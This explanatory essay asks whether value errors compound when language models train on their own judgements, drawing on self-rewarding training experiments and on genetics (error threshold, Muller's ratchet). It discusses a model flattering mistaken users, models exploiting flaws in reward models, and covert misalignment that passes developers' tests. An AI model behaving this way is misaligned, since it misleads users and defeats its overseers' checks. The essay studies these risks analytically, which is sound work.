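# Can Small Value Errors Accumulate Irreversibly When AI Models Train on Their Own Judgements?

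## How a model trains on its own judgements, and what a value error is

Developers build a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no settled way of treating people. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, for instance whether it refuses a dangerous request or tells someone that their sums are wrong. In the classic form of post-training, people judge which of two answers is better, and training moves the model towards the answers they prefer.

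Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers have handed a growing part of the work to models. In the fullest form of this, a single model writes answers, scores them and trains on its own scores, and the resulting model repeats the process. Self-preference optimisation means training a model towards whichever of its own answers it, or a copy of it, judges to be better. The name refers to who does the judging, and is separate from the bias towards their own writing that researchers have measured in model judges. A generation is one full round of writing, scoring and training, and a lineage is a chain of models, each trained on outputs of the one before.

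No training run reproduces its developers' intentions perfectly. If each model in a lineage inherits its predecessor's small departures from those intentions and adds a few of its own, the departures might build up until nobody can remove them, or they might disappear over successive models. Geneticists asked the same question about genomes decades before it arose for language models.

### One generation, step by step

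Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the loop in its present form in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first gave Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, conventional training on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. After that, the model supplied its own feedback.

A generation begins with a batch of prompts. In this experiment, a separate, fixed model wrote them. The model in training produces four candidate answers to each prompt, sampled with enough randomness that they differ. The same model then uses grading instructions to score each answer from 0 to 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Because a language model's scores vary between attempts, the experimenters averaged three scores for each answer. The highest-scoring answer becomes the "chosen" one and the lowest the "rejected" one,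 and the experimenters discarded prompts whose best and worst answers tied. The first pass yielded 3,964 pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Training on these pairs makes the chosen answers more probable relative to the rejected ones.

The new model then replaces the old one in every role. It generates and scores the next candidates. In the standard version of the method, it also becomes the reference, the fixed point for measuring how far the next update moves the model.

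The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, rose from 9.9% to 20.4% across three models. The judge's agreement with human rankings also rose, from 78.7% to 80.4% to 81.7%, although it had no further training in grading. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the first of the three models was trained on the seed data, leaving only two self-judged updates, and Yuan and colleagues ran no safety evaluation.

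Longer runs have done less well. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) includes a four-round run of the same method, with a control on answer length, in which the judge's agreement with humans rose from 63.0% to 64.1%, fell to 60.2%, then rose to 61.5%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the original method to mathematics with a 72-billion-parameter model, and the average score fell from 58.5 to 55.8 between the third model and the fourth, though I would not rely on that drop as evidence.

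 It comes almost entirely from two short competition tests, where a handful of questions moves the average.

### How much current training works this way

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost all modern post-training includes a preference stage, in which earlier models write or rank the candidate responses. It also notes that developers increasingly train directly on model-written examples, and that the web text used for pretraining contains more and more model output. A developer can therefore end up with a partial self-judging loop without setting one up.

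Fuller loops are now common in research. In *SIGMA* (2026), a model learns to follow a model spec, a document describing the behaviour its developers want. The model judges its own answers throughout, checking each one against a list of criteria for that prompt (a rubric) and against the whole spec. *EvoLM* (2026) trains one model to write both answers and rubrics, while a frozen judge applies the rubrics. Part of the case for having a model score itself is that it works. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters reached 74.8% average task success when it scored itself by its own rubrics, against 73.1% when a much stronger outside model wrote the rubrics and did the scoring. However, the small model had learned from verified outcomes how to write rubrics, so its judgement did not come from the lineage alone.

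None of these works gives the share of a frontier model's training data that models wrote or scored. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, though this code is not training data. The article also raises the possibility that today's rare misalignment "could compound as the models build their successors".

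### A model that flatters one time in twenty

Suppose developers want a model to correct users who make mistakes. When a user is wrong, the model does so in 95% of its answers. In the other 5%, it flatters the user by praising the faulty reasoning and moving on. The disposition to correct users is the intended value and flattery is the deviation, each measured by the share of answers that show it.

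In one generation, if every answer has the same 5% chance of flattering, all four candidates correct the user on about 81% of the prompts, so the judge can't choose between flattery and correction there. On the remaining 19%, at least one candidate flatters, and it may be chosen, rejected or unused. A judge indifferent to flattery will choose it about as often as it rejects it, so the training pushes toward and away from flattery roughly cancel. A judge with a slight preference for agreeable answers will upset that balance. In practice, flattery probably clusters, occurring often when someone shares a poem and rarely when someone adds up figures. Clustering leaves fewer prompts where the candidates include both kinds of answer.

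The share of flattering answers can also change without the judge's involvement. A copying error is a change between parent and child model that nobody selected for. Training on pairs about recipes and spreadsheets adjusts the same network that produces answers to mistaken users, and this may turn some corrections into flattery even though no judge compared the two. The rate of copying errors per generation is *u*. If *u* is 0.002, two in every thousand answers that would have been corrections become flattery, and the share rises from 5% to 5.19%.

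A copying error is easy to confuse with selection for something nobody wanted. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the average answer length more than doubled over the three models, although length was not a criterion in the grading instructions. This growth was probably selection by the judge, because judges often score longer answers higher.

### The training objective

Preference training of this kind aims at a compromise, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write in the form that most later work uses:

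$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the model in training, *x* is a prompt and *y* is the model's answer. The reward *r*(*x*,*y*) is the judge's score, and 𝔼 is the average over prompts and answers, so the first term is the average score. The second term penalises the model for diverging from the reference model, π_ref. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The number β sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model near the kind of answer that the judge can score accurately and preserves variety in its answers, which might otherwise collapse to a single high-scoring one.

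The objective has an exact solution. Each answer's new probability is its probability under the reference, multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains towards this solution from pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without first building a separate reward model.

For the flattering model, the solution gives a rule for updating the odds of flattery, which start at 1 to 19, or 5%. If the judge scores flattery higher than correction by a gap Δ, one ideal update multiplies those odds by exp(Δ/β). If Δ is a tenth of β, the multiplier is 1.105, and flattery rises from 5% to 5.5%. With β at 0.1, the value in the original experiment, that gap corresponds under DPO's statistical model to a judge that picks the flattering answer 50.25% of the time. Real training stops well short of the ideal update, so the 5.5% figure illustrates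 the calculation rather than forecasting a result.

### Freezing the reference or the judge

Everything so far concerns a single update. Over many generations, much depends on which parts of the formula the developers replace.

When the judge's scores are held constant, the effect of repeated training depends on the reference model. If the original model remains the reference, the optimum is still 5.5% flattery after thirty rounds. If each new model becomes the next reference, every round multiplies the odds of flattery again. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, prove that *K* ideal rounds with a moving reference equal one round with the penalty cut from β to β/*K*. Flattery then reaches 12.5% after ten rounds and 51% after thirty. If the judge instead marks flattery down by the same gap, thirty rounds bring it below 0.3%. *Your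 Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) shows that training with a fixed judge and a moving reference brings the model steadily closer to that judge's optimum.

Developers have a practical reason to update the reference. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), a model whose reference was updated every round beat one with a fixed reference by a large margin, though the variety of its outputs fell rapidly. Updating the reference has a second drawback when the scores contain mistakes. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), Fu and Xue ran three rounds with an outside judge and deliberately reversed one in ten of its preferences. Performance peaked in the second round and fell in the third. They attribute the decline to using a model that has learned from wrong labels as the reference for the next update. Consistent with this, results improved when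 they built the reference by merging all the earlier models instead.

Replacing the judge has a different effect, because the scores now change from one generation to the next. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, formalize this fully closed loop, with the current model as both judge and reference, and prove that it stabilizes itself under certain conditions. The cleanest experimental comparison comes from Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on safety questions and used GPT-5 as an outside check on its answers. Without intervention, the share of acceptable answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2% in three rounds.

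Then they flipped 15% of the judge's correct verdicts, in the first round only, and split the lineage in two. One branch replaced the judge each round as usual. The other kept a frozen copy of the original judge, while the model continued to train on fresh answers. Both branches lost about half a point from the corrupted first update. Over the next two rounds, the branch with the replaced judge lost another 12.8 points, and the branch with the frozen judge lost 0.1.

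That one change made a large difference, so most of the compounding came from the judge. The size of the loss also depends on how many verdicts are wrong. With only 5% of correct verdicts flipped, the later loss was 1.6 points, and the loop still finished slightly ahead of where it began. These results come from one model on one task over three rounds. Freezing the judge also gives up any chance of the improvement in grading that Yuan and colleagues observed.

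### What "irreversible" could mean

In the weakest sense, an error is irreversible if the training loop will not undo it by itself. Suppose flattery has reached 30%, and it stays there or climbs when the developers run ten more generations with the same set-up. The replaced-judge branch in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues behaved this way for as long as it ran. Quality kept falling even though the experimenters stopped corrupting verdicts after the first round. A better judge may still correct this kind of error.

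A stronger claim is that the lineage has lost what it needs to undo the error. Preference training multiplies probabilities that already exist, so it can make a rare answer common but cannot bring back one whose probability is zero, as Shu and colleagues state explicitly. Language models seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, but a rare answer may not be sampled. If only one answer in a thousand still corrects the user and the model samples four candidates per prompt, about four prompts in a thousand will have a correction among their candidates. On the other 996, even a perfect judge has no correction to prefer. The supervised stage of *SIGMA* discards a prompt when no candidate fully satisfies the spec, so the worst-affected prompts would drop out of training. A lineage can also lose the ability to judge corrections, if the model still writes one occasionally but scores it as rude.

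In the strongest sense of irreversible, even outsiders with saved models cannot undo the error. Developers can store every model in a lineage, along with the human-written data that started it. Going back to an earlier model removes any errors that came later, but also loses whatever the later generations gained. The frozen judge and the merged reference both rely on saved models. An error would survive a return to an earlier model only if every saved model already had it, or if nobody could tell a flawed model from a sound one. A lineage might therefore lose the ability to correct anyone's mistakes and be unable to recover it alone, even though developers could still restore a saved model that corrects 95% of mistakes.

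## The error threshold and Muller's ratchet

Organisms copy their genomes when they reproduce, and some copies contain mistakes. In a well-adapted organism, most mistakes that have any effect are harmful. Selection tends to remove them because damaged individuals leave fewer offspring, but it can fail. In 1964 the geneticist Hermann Muller argued that a finite population whose members never mix their genomes will lose its least damaged members by chance, then the next least damaged, and so on, with no way to recover them. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen found that above a certain rate of copying errors, the best-adapted type disappears however large the population is.

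The error threshold and Muller's ratchet are easy to confuse because both describe a population that moves away from its best genome. Baake and Gabriel review the mathematics of each in *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift* and trace them to different causes. Both models are simple enough to work through by hand.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a population contains a best type that reproduces σ times as fast as all the others. Each of its offspring is a perfect copy with probability *Q*, and otherwise joins the rest. The rest never produce the best type. If the best type makes up a share *x* of this generation, it leaves σ*x* offspring for every 1 − *x* that the others leave, and only a fraction *Q* of those σ*x* are perfect copies. Its share of the next generation is therefore

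$$x' = \frac{\sigma Q x}{\sigma x + 1 - x}$$

The share stops changing when *x*′ equals *x*. Dividing both sides by *x* then leaves σ*x* + 1 − *x* = σ*Q*, which gives

$$x^{*} = \frac{\sigma Q - 1}{\sigma - 1}$$

This is positive only if σ*Q* is greater than 1. The product σ*Q* is the number of perfect copies the best type leaves for each offspring of an ordinary individual. In *Quasispecies Made Simple*, Bull, Meyers and Lachmann use the term "replacement rate" for a type's reproduction multiplied by the fraction of its offspring that escape mutation. The type with the higher replacement rate wins in the long run, even if it reproduces more slowly.

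If the best type has a 10% advantage, σ is 1.1. When 95% of its offspring are perfect copies, σ*Q* is 1.045 and the best type settles at 45% of the population. When only 90% are perfect, σ*Q* is 0.99 and the best type disappears. The threshold is at a *Q* of about 0.909.

In this model, crossing the threshold doesn't cause a sudden collapse, although Eigen's term for it, "error catastrophe", suggests one. The best type's settled share falls in a straight line as copying gets worse, from 45% at *Q* = 0.95 to 12% at 0.92 and 1% at 0.91, and reaches zero at the threshold. Past that point, the best type still disappears slowly. With *Q* at 0.90, a population that starts with only the best type still has 5% of it after 100 generations and 1.4% after 200. Bull and colleagues stress that an error catastrophe is a change in where the population ends up, which is separate from how it gets there.

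Genome length enters through *Q*. If each letter has a probability *p* of being wrong, and errors at different letters are independent, a genome of *L* letters comes out perfect with probability

$$Q = (1-p)^{L}$$

Longer genomes are more likely to contain a copying error. RNA viruses, which have genomes of RNA instead of DNA, make roughly one mistake per 1,000 to 100,000 letters, according to *Increased Fidelity Reduces Poliovirus Fitness and Virulence under Selective Pressure in Mice*. At the highest of these rates, a 50-letter genome is copied without error 95% of the time and a 100-letter genome 90% of the time. If the error-free type reproduces 10% faster than its rivals, selection can maintain it at 50 letters but not at 100, and the limit is 95 letters. If it reproduces twice as fast, the limit rises to 692. For small advantages, the highest tolerable error rate per letter is roughly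 the advantage divided by the genome's length.

Eigen developed the model with the origin of life in mind, when the first replicating molecules presumably copied themselves badly. Biologists have since applied it much more widely. Across many organisms, species with longer genomes make fewer errors per letter, and some biologists have inferred from this that mutation rates evolved to stay below the threshold. Baake and Gabriel doubt the inference because it assumes that one wrong letter anywhere in the genome does as much damage as any number of errors could.

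### The threshold depends on the landscape

That assumption is the main weakness of the model. A "fitness landscape" assigns a rate of reproduction to every possible genome. In Eigen's landscape, the perfect genome reproduces fastest and all others reproduce at the same lower rate, so a genome with one error does no better than a genome with fifty.

Suppose instead that every wrong letter cuts reproduction by the same proportion. Baake and Gabriel report that this multiplicative landscape has no error threshold, and that average fitness and genetic order fade gradually as the error rate rises. In *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?*, Altenberg (2019) goes further and calls the error catastrophe an artefact of the spike. He shows that selection on a multiplicative landscape preserves a fixed amount of information per letter, so the total information grows with the genome's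 length, which has no upper limit.

If each wrong letter reduces fitness by 10% and one letter in a thousand changes per generation, his formula implies that selection keeps each position correct in about 99% of the population, however many positions there are. A genome of 1,000 letters then carries ten errors on average, and only about one individual in 21,000 has a perfect copy. The best type has almost disappeared, but about 92% of the genetic information survives by Altenberg's measure, which subtracts the remaining uncertainty at each position. On Eigen's landscape, with the same error rate and a similar advantage for the best type, selection could not maintain a genome of 100 letters.

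Altenberg constructs another landscape, with 15 positions, on which the population passes through four thresholds as the mutation rate rises, switching back and forth between two opposite kinds of genome while average fitness declines smoothly. In the cases mathematicians have solved, thresholds tend to occur when each further error does less harm than the last, as on Eigen's plain, where errors after the first do none, and do not occur when each further error does equal or greater harm. But Baake and Gabriel call the known examples case studies and offer no general rule.

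### Survival of the flattest

Eigen's model gives every type except the best the same fitness, and so also assumes that mutation reduces only the best type's numbers. The best type loses offspring to copying errors, whereas mutated offspring of the other types still count among the rest. An error threshold requires mutation to affect the two groups unequally. Bull and colleagues show this with two types that both suffer from mutation, but to different degrees.

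In one of their examples, the better type leaves three offspring and its rival leaves two, but mutation spoils the better type's offspring twice as often. If mutation spoils 10% of the rival's offspring and 20% of the better type's, the better type still leaves more intact offspring, 2.4 against 1.8. If the rates rise to 30% and 60%, the better type leaves only 1.2 and the rival 1.4. The two types are equal when the rival loses 25% of its offspring, and above that rate the rival takes over even though it reproduces more slowly.

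Biologists call this "survival of the flattest". Genomes on a lower, broader fitness peak outcompete those on a higher, narrower one, because a small step away from the broad peak reduces fitness little or not at all. The broad peak usually consists of many genomes that produce the same working organism, so most mutations turn one of these genomes into another. Researchers have demonstrated the effect in self-copying computer programs and in simulated RNA molecules.

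The threshold for losing the best type differs from the threshold for losing the whole population. In this example, the population survives the loss of the better type because the rival still leaves more than one intact copy of itself. The population dies out only when mutation spoils half of the rival's offspring.

### Deriving the ratchet

Muller's argument does not depend on a threshold. Joseph Felsenstein named it Muller's ratchet in 1974, and John Haigh gave it a mathematical form in 1978. In Haigh's model, a population has a constant size *N* and reproduces without recombination, the mixing of two parents' genomes that happens in sexual reproduction. Each newborn acquires *U* new harmful mutations on average, and mutations never reverse. Each mutation reduces the number of offspring by the same fraction *s*, so an individual with *k* mutations leaves (1 − *s*)^*k* times as many offspring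 as one with none.

In a very large population, selection and mutation come into balance. Heinzel, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2026), in *A small noise approximation for Muller's Ratchet*, give a short route to the result. Assume that the number of mutations per individual follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent rare events, and call its average θ. Selection lowers the average to θ(1 − *s*), new mutations raise it by *U*, and the distribution remains Poisson after both steps. In balance the gain equals the loss, so θ*s* = *U* and θ = *U*/*s*. The Poisson distribution gives a probability of *e*^(−θ) to a count of zero, and the number of undamaged individuals is therefore

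$$n_0 = N e^{-U/s}$$

In a population of 10,000 individuals with an average of 0.1 new mutations each, the number without any mutations depends on how harmful each mutation is. If every mutation reduces reproduction by 5%, the average individual carries two mutations and about 1,353 individuals carry none. If every mutation reduces it by only 1%, the average individual carries ten and the expected number with none is 0.45. Milder mutations leave fewer undamaged individuals because selection takes longer to remove them. Average fitness is about 90% of the undamaged level in both cases, because the larger number of mutations exactly offsets their smaller effect, so measuring it would not reveal this difference.

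### What happens in a click

In a finite population, the number of offspring each individual leaves depends partly on luck. The undamaged class therefore shrinks in some generations and grows in others, and eventually none of its members leaves an undamaged descendant. Geneticists call this event a click of the ratchet. The fittest individuals in the population now carry one mutation. Their descendants acquire further mutations in turn, until this class disappears too.

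The click is permanent because the model leaves out reverse mutations. Descendants carry all their ancestors' mutations plus any new ones, so a line that has one mutation cannot produce a line that has none. In real genomes a mutation can reverse, but in a long genome the next error will almost certainly fall somewhere else. *Evolutionary models for simple biosystems* (Bagnoli, 2018) says that the probability of returning to an earlier sequence approaches zero as the genome grows.

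Heinzel and colleagues regard an exact formula for how often the ratchet clicks as out of reach. They identify the key quantity as *N* × *s* × *e*^(−*U*/*s*), the size of the undamaged class multiplied by the fitness lost per mutation. Clicks are rare when this product is large but frequent when it is near one, even if the undamaged class looks safe.

Their simulations support this. In one set, 10,000 individuals each acquired an average of 0.04 mutations per generation, and each mutation reduced fitness by 1%. The formula for *n*₀ gives 183 undamaged individuals, yet in 942 of 1,000 runs the class had died out at least once within 2,000 generations. In another set, they held the expected size of the class at 100 and varied the strength of selection, adjusting the mutation rate to match. The first click came after an average of about 412 generations when a mutation reduced fitness by 1%,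 796 when it reduced fitness by 5%, and 4,142 when it reduced fitness by 10%. Stronger selection moves a shrinking class back towards its normal size before chance can eliminate it. For the earlier example with 1,353 undamaged individuals, the quantity is 68, well into the range where clicks are rare.

Each click multiplies fitness by 1 − *s*. Haigh's model keeps the population at full size, which is reasonable as long as the survivors still produce more offspring than the habitat can hold. In 1990 Michael Lynch and Wilfried Gabriel modelled what happens once the average individual leaves fewer than one viable offspring. The population begins to shrink, the ratchet clicks faster as it does, and extinction follows quickly. They called this mutational meltdown. Mutations of intermediate harm bring it on soonest, because very mild ones produce many clicks that barely lower fitness and very harmful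 ones seldom spread through the population.

### How the two processes differ

The error threshold appears in an infinite population, where chance has no effect. It depends on two rates of reproduction, and if the best type's rate is too low compared with the other, the best type is certain to disappear. In Haigh's model, the undamaged class always persists in an infinite population, at the share *e*^(−*U*/*s*). It can be lost only by chance, and only in a finite population.

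The reason is that the two models assume different fitness landscapes. Günter Wagner and Peter Krall, whose proof Baake and Gabriel summarise, considered an infinite population with an extremely long genome, in which fitness falls as mutations build up. They showed that the best type persists at every mutation rate below one per genome if, and only if, fitness has no floor above zero. Eigen's plain is such a floor. Genomes that have reached it can gather more errors without losing fitness, so mutation cannot slow their reproduction, and a high enough error rate lets them overtake the best type. On Haigh's landscape, damaged lines keep losing fitness as they gather errors, so selection can always act against them.

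A finite population can suffer from both the error threshold and Muller's ratchet. Martin Nowak and Peter Schuster simulated finite populations on Eigen's landscape and found that the best type disappeared at a lower error rate than the infinite-population model predicts. The gap shrank roughly as one over the square root of the population size. Bull and colleagues point out that even below the threshold, chance will eventually remove the best type if no mutation can restore it. Above the threshold, the loss comes much sooner because selection favours it.

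### What stops them

Enlarging the population slows the ratchet, and the size needed depends on *U*/*s*. In the example with 0.45 undamaged individuals, raising that number to 1,353 would take a population of about 30 million. Population size has little effect on the error threshold. A larger population can get closer to the infinite model's limit but never pass it, so the remedies are instead more accurate copying, a shorter genome or stronger selection.

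Back mutation turns a damaged genome into an undamaged one. Bull and colleagues prove that with any back mutation at all there is no strict threshold, because damaged genomes keep regenerating the best type. But a very low rate makes little practical difference. In the earlier example, where 90% of copies are perfect and the best type disappears, the best type would instead settle at about 6% if one in every thousand offspring of the others mutated back, and at 0.1% if one in 100,000 did. Back mutation also stops the ratchet completely, but only after some damage, since a nearly perfect genome has few errors to reverse. As errors accumulate, reversals become more frequent, until they match the new damage and fitness stops falling.

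Compensating mutations act in the same way, but they leave the original error in place and repair its effect by changing something else. They are probably more common than exact reversals, because a defect may have many possible remedies. In models with compensation, the population settles at a fixed average distance from the best genome, and its genes keep changing while its fitness holds steady. Howe and Denver (2008), in *Muller's Ratchet and compensatory mutation in Caenorhabditis briggsae mitochondrial genome evolution*, found signs of both the ratchet and compensation in wild roundworms. Mitochondria, the cell's energy producers, have small genomes of their own. Many of the worms had mitochondria with harmful deletions, and worms with more of these mitochondria tended to have fewer offspring. Some lines also had mutations that probably limit the deletions.

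Muller saw recombination as the remedy. Two individuals damaged in different places can have an undamaged child, so a lost class can come back. In some models, a small amount of recombination has a large effect. *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation* considers a population of 1,000 plants that reproduce almost entirely without sex. If 6% of reproduction involves recombination, the least damaged class returns within a single generation. Without recombination, the ratchet would click once every 32 to 3,570 generations, depending on the formula and the harm per mutation.

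Bacteria do not reproduce sexually, but they can take up stray DNA from their surroundings. The simulations in *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet* show that this can counter the ratchet, even though much of the DNA comes from dead cells, which on average carried more mutations than living ones. Transfer adds more harmful mutations than it removes on average, but it occasionally produces a genome with fewer than any other in the population, which selection then favors. Transfer has to be frequent enough for this to work, and larger populations need less of it.

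Recombination does not always stop fitness from declining. *Reversions mask the contribution of adaptive evolution in microbiomes* models gut bacteria with very many mutations, each only slightly harmful. Fitness kept falling even with a billion bacteria and with recombination reversing a given mutation 500 times as often as back mutation does. That ratio is higher than in real bacteria, where estimates stay below 50. Recombination can recreate a better genome, but selection on each difference was too weak to spread it before new mutations arrived.

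Recombination can even do harm near the error threshold. The best type is rare there, so nearly all its partners are damaged, and mixing with them breaks up good genomes faster than it assembles new ones. Bull and colleagues say that recombination could either help or hurt, and that nobody has fully explained its effect.

### Experiments on the ratchet

Experimenters speed up the ratchet in the laboratory by shrinking the population. In 1990, Lin Chao did this with φ6, a virus that infects bacteria, by repeatedly starting new cultures from a single individual. Fitness fell significantly across 20 lineages. *The Signatures of Natural Selection and Molecular Evolution*, a later study of a virus that infects fungi, reports mostly neutral or harmful changes over repeated transfers and lists four other RNA viruses, including HIV-1, with similar results.

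A population of one is an awkward test of Muller's idea, because the whole population immediately shares that individual's mutations and selection has almost no chance to act. Baake and Gabriel report the geneticist Brian Charlesworth's objection that such experiments show only that harmful mutations occur. They add that viruses also lose fitness under less severe bottlenecks. This is better evidence because selection does compete with chance in those populations.

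Viruses also mutate unusually fast. In 1996 Dan Andersson and Diarmaid Hughes tested the ratchet in *Salmonella*, a bacterium that mutates far more slowly, by growing lineages that could not exchange genes. According to *The Evolutionary Maintenance of Amino Acid Prototrophy in Escherichia coli*, harmful mutations accumulated, and some lineages lost the ability to make an amino acid, one of the building blocks of proteins.

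The same article gives a reason to be careful about extending the result to nature. *E. coli*, a close relative of *Salmonella*, needs 59 genes to make its amino acids, and a mutation disables each gene about once in every one to ten million copies. Without selection to preserve these genes, a lineage would lose one within about 17,000 to 170,000 generations. Yet wild *E. coli* can generally still make all their amino acids, while *Shigella*, which lives in human hosts, usually cannot. Across bacteria, the loss is most common where the surroundings supply amino acids, which suggests that selection preserves the ability only where it matters.

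The record among animals and plants is similarly mixed. Species that give up sex tend to last only about 10,000 to 100,000 generations, which is roughly what the ratchet predicts. But the bdelloid rotifers, tiny aquatic animals that reproduce without sex, are a very old group. Baake and Gabriel suggest that their harsh habitats may make selection against mutations unusually strong.

### Has anyone observed an error catastrophe?

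Researchers have tested Eigen's idea by raising the mutation rates of viruses. John Holland and colleagues did this first, with poliovirus and vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock, and found that neither could tolerate much of an increase. In the experiments that Baake and Gabriel review, viruses died out at two to three times their natural mutation rate. Other groups later used mutation-causing drugs to damage HIV-1 and wipe out foot-and-mouth virus. *Arenaviruses and Lethal Mutagenesis* notes that extinction was more likely when the viruses were few and already in poor condition.

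The most prominent case is ribavirin, an antiviral drug that doctors had used for decades without knowing how it worked. Shane Crotty and colleagues showed that it causes mutations in poliovirus. Ribavirin resembles one of the letters of RNA closely enough for the virus to build it into new genomes, but it can pair with two different letters, so the next round of copying often inserts the wrong one. *Structure and functionality in flavivirus NS-proteins* recounts that poliovirus grown in ribavirin concentrations of up to 1 millimole per litre accumulated mutations, and the population weakened over several rounds of replication.

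Many virologists describe results like these as an error catastrophe. *A Multi-Step Process of Viral Adaptation to a Mutagenic Nucleoside Analogue* uses Eigen's theory to predict that a high enough mutation rate will extinguish a virus, and calls this prediction "amply confirmed" in cell cultures and living animals. Bull and colleagues reject the inference because Eigen's theory predicts that a hardier type will replace the best one, not that everything will die. A population dies out when even its best replicator leaves fewer than one intact copy of itself, which can happen whether or not the population crosses an error threshold first.

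The high share of lethal mutations supports their side. *Replicative Homeostasis III* cites estimates that about 40% of single random mutations kill an RNA virus and another 30% are harmful but not lethal. Eigen's threshold depends on damaged genomes surviving and crowding out intact ones. Lethal mutations remove offspring from damaged and intact lines alike, which pushes the whole population towards extinction without giving the damaged lines an advantage. The article also argues that if ribavirin caused an error catastrophe, it should cure hepatitis C by itself, and it does not. That argument is weaker, because the drug might cause mutations in patients but too few for an error catastrophe.

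It is also unclear whether mutation is what kills the virus in every case. Ribavirin also depletes the cell's supply of GTP, one of the raw materials for RNA, and this appears to be its main effect on flaviviruses, the family that includes yellow fever virus. *Hydrogen Bonding (Base Pairing) in Antiviral Activity* reports repeated findings against the error-catastrophe explanation for flaviviruses and for paramyxoviruses, another virus family. The review *Lethal Mutagenesis of RNA Viruses and Approved Drugs with Antiviral Mutagenic Activity* concludes that ribavirin's mechanism remains largely unclear, probably because the drug has several targets.

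The evidence is better for the balance between mutation and selection below the threshold. Christina Burch and Chao isolated an unusually fit φ6 virus and let it reproduce under unchanged conditions. Its descendants' fitness fell to the level of the culture it had come from and stayed there, as one would expect if the original virus had been a rare, nearly intact member of a mostly damaged population.

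Bull and colleagues wrote in 2005 that nobody had yet demonstrated an error threshold. An experiment would have to raise the mutation rate while keeping the population alive, and show a fast-replicating but fragile type giving way to a slower, sturdier one. They thought the best candidates were RNA molecules that researchers evolve in test tubes. Sequencing can show which type has taken over, and there is no host cell for a drug to poison.

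## The case that small errors build up

Selection can keep a model's values from drifting only where the judge scores good and bad answers differently. A deviation that doesn't affect the score has a selection strength of zero, so nothing in the loop removes it. The argument that small errors build up depends largely on such deviations.

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) call their version of this argument the Alignment Drift Hypothesis in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*. Under this hypothesis, an AI system that starts out with the values its developers intended will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, "even if these modifications select for alignment with fixed and unreliable metrics". A modification could be a round of training or a change to the system's long-term memory, so the hypothesis covers more than self-preference optimisation.

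Suppose the judge of the flattering model always rejects open flattery but misses a subtler kind, in which the model mentions the mistake so gently that the user never notices. If the copying-error rate is 0.002 and one error in ten produces the subtle kind, two in every 10,000 sound answers become subtly flattering each generation. If none of these answers becomes sound again, subtle flattery reaches 2% after 100 generations and 18% after 1,000, although the judge reports no flattery at any point.

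### The argument from entropy

A warm pot in a cold room loses heat because random molecular motion spreads the heat out, and there are far more ways for heat to be spread out than concentrated. Clymer and colleagues suggest that an aligned model is in a similarly specific state, so random changes to its weights or memory will tend to move it out of that state. Developers can counter this by selecting for alignment, much as a burner keeps the pot warm.

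A burner eventually runs out of gas. Clymer and colleagues offer a different reason to think selection is also limited, and suspect that the resemblance is a coincidence. When researchers train a language model against a fixed reward model for too long, it learns to exploit the reward model's flaws, for instance by filling answers with high-scoring words such as "wedding". Researchers therefore limit the number of training steps. On this view, random drift acts like a tiny but constant reward for misalignment, and will eventually lead the model to exploit the flaws in any fixed test.

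The example doesn't fully support this last step. Unlike random changes, training against a reward model pushes consistently towards whatever scores well.

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) state the entropy argument mathematically. They define safety as closeness to an ideal distribution of answers, and consider a closed loop in which each generation depends only on the one before. A standard theorem of information theory implies that the system's information about the ideal can never increase. Rare behaviours may also be missing from the training data. A behaviour that appears in one answer in 5,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a training set of 5,000 answers.

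Wang and colleagues conclude that safety in such a system degrades irreversibly. But even if information cannot increase, it may stay constant. The decline in their proof comes from a separate assumption that a behaviour becomes less likely, on average, whenever the training set contains neither it nor anything similar. A judge trained on human data and then frozen would also keep all its information about the ideal from one generation to the next.

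### Why drift would favour hidden flaws

Clymer and colleagues raise a more basic objection to their own argument. Developers would notice and correct most kinds of misalignment, so a model would have to drift into a kind that passes their tests. Like alignment, this is a very specific state, so it is unclear why random change would lead from alignment to this state and not back again.

Clymer and colleagues suggest a counting argument for how small errors could build up. Some regions of the space of possible model weights contain aligned models, and others contain covertly misaligned models that perform equally well in training. The argument requires the covertly misaligned regions to be much larger in total. It also requires a path between the two kinds of region along which training performance stays good, since otherwise training would push a drifting model back. Finally, long training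 must tend to leave models in the larger regions, wherever they started. Clymer and colleagues knew of no tests of these claims.

In genetic terms, the argument concerns the rates of mutation and back mutation. Suppose a fraction *u* of sound answers becomes covertly flattering each generation, and a fraction *v* of covertly flattering answers becomes sound again. If the judge cannot tell the two apart, the share of covert flattery settles at

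$$d^{*} = \frac{u}{u+v}$$

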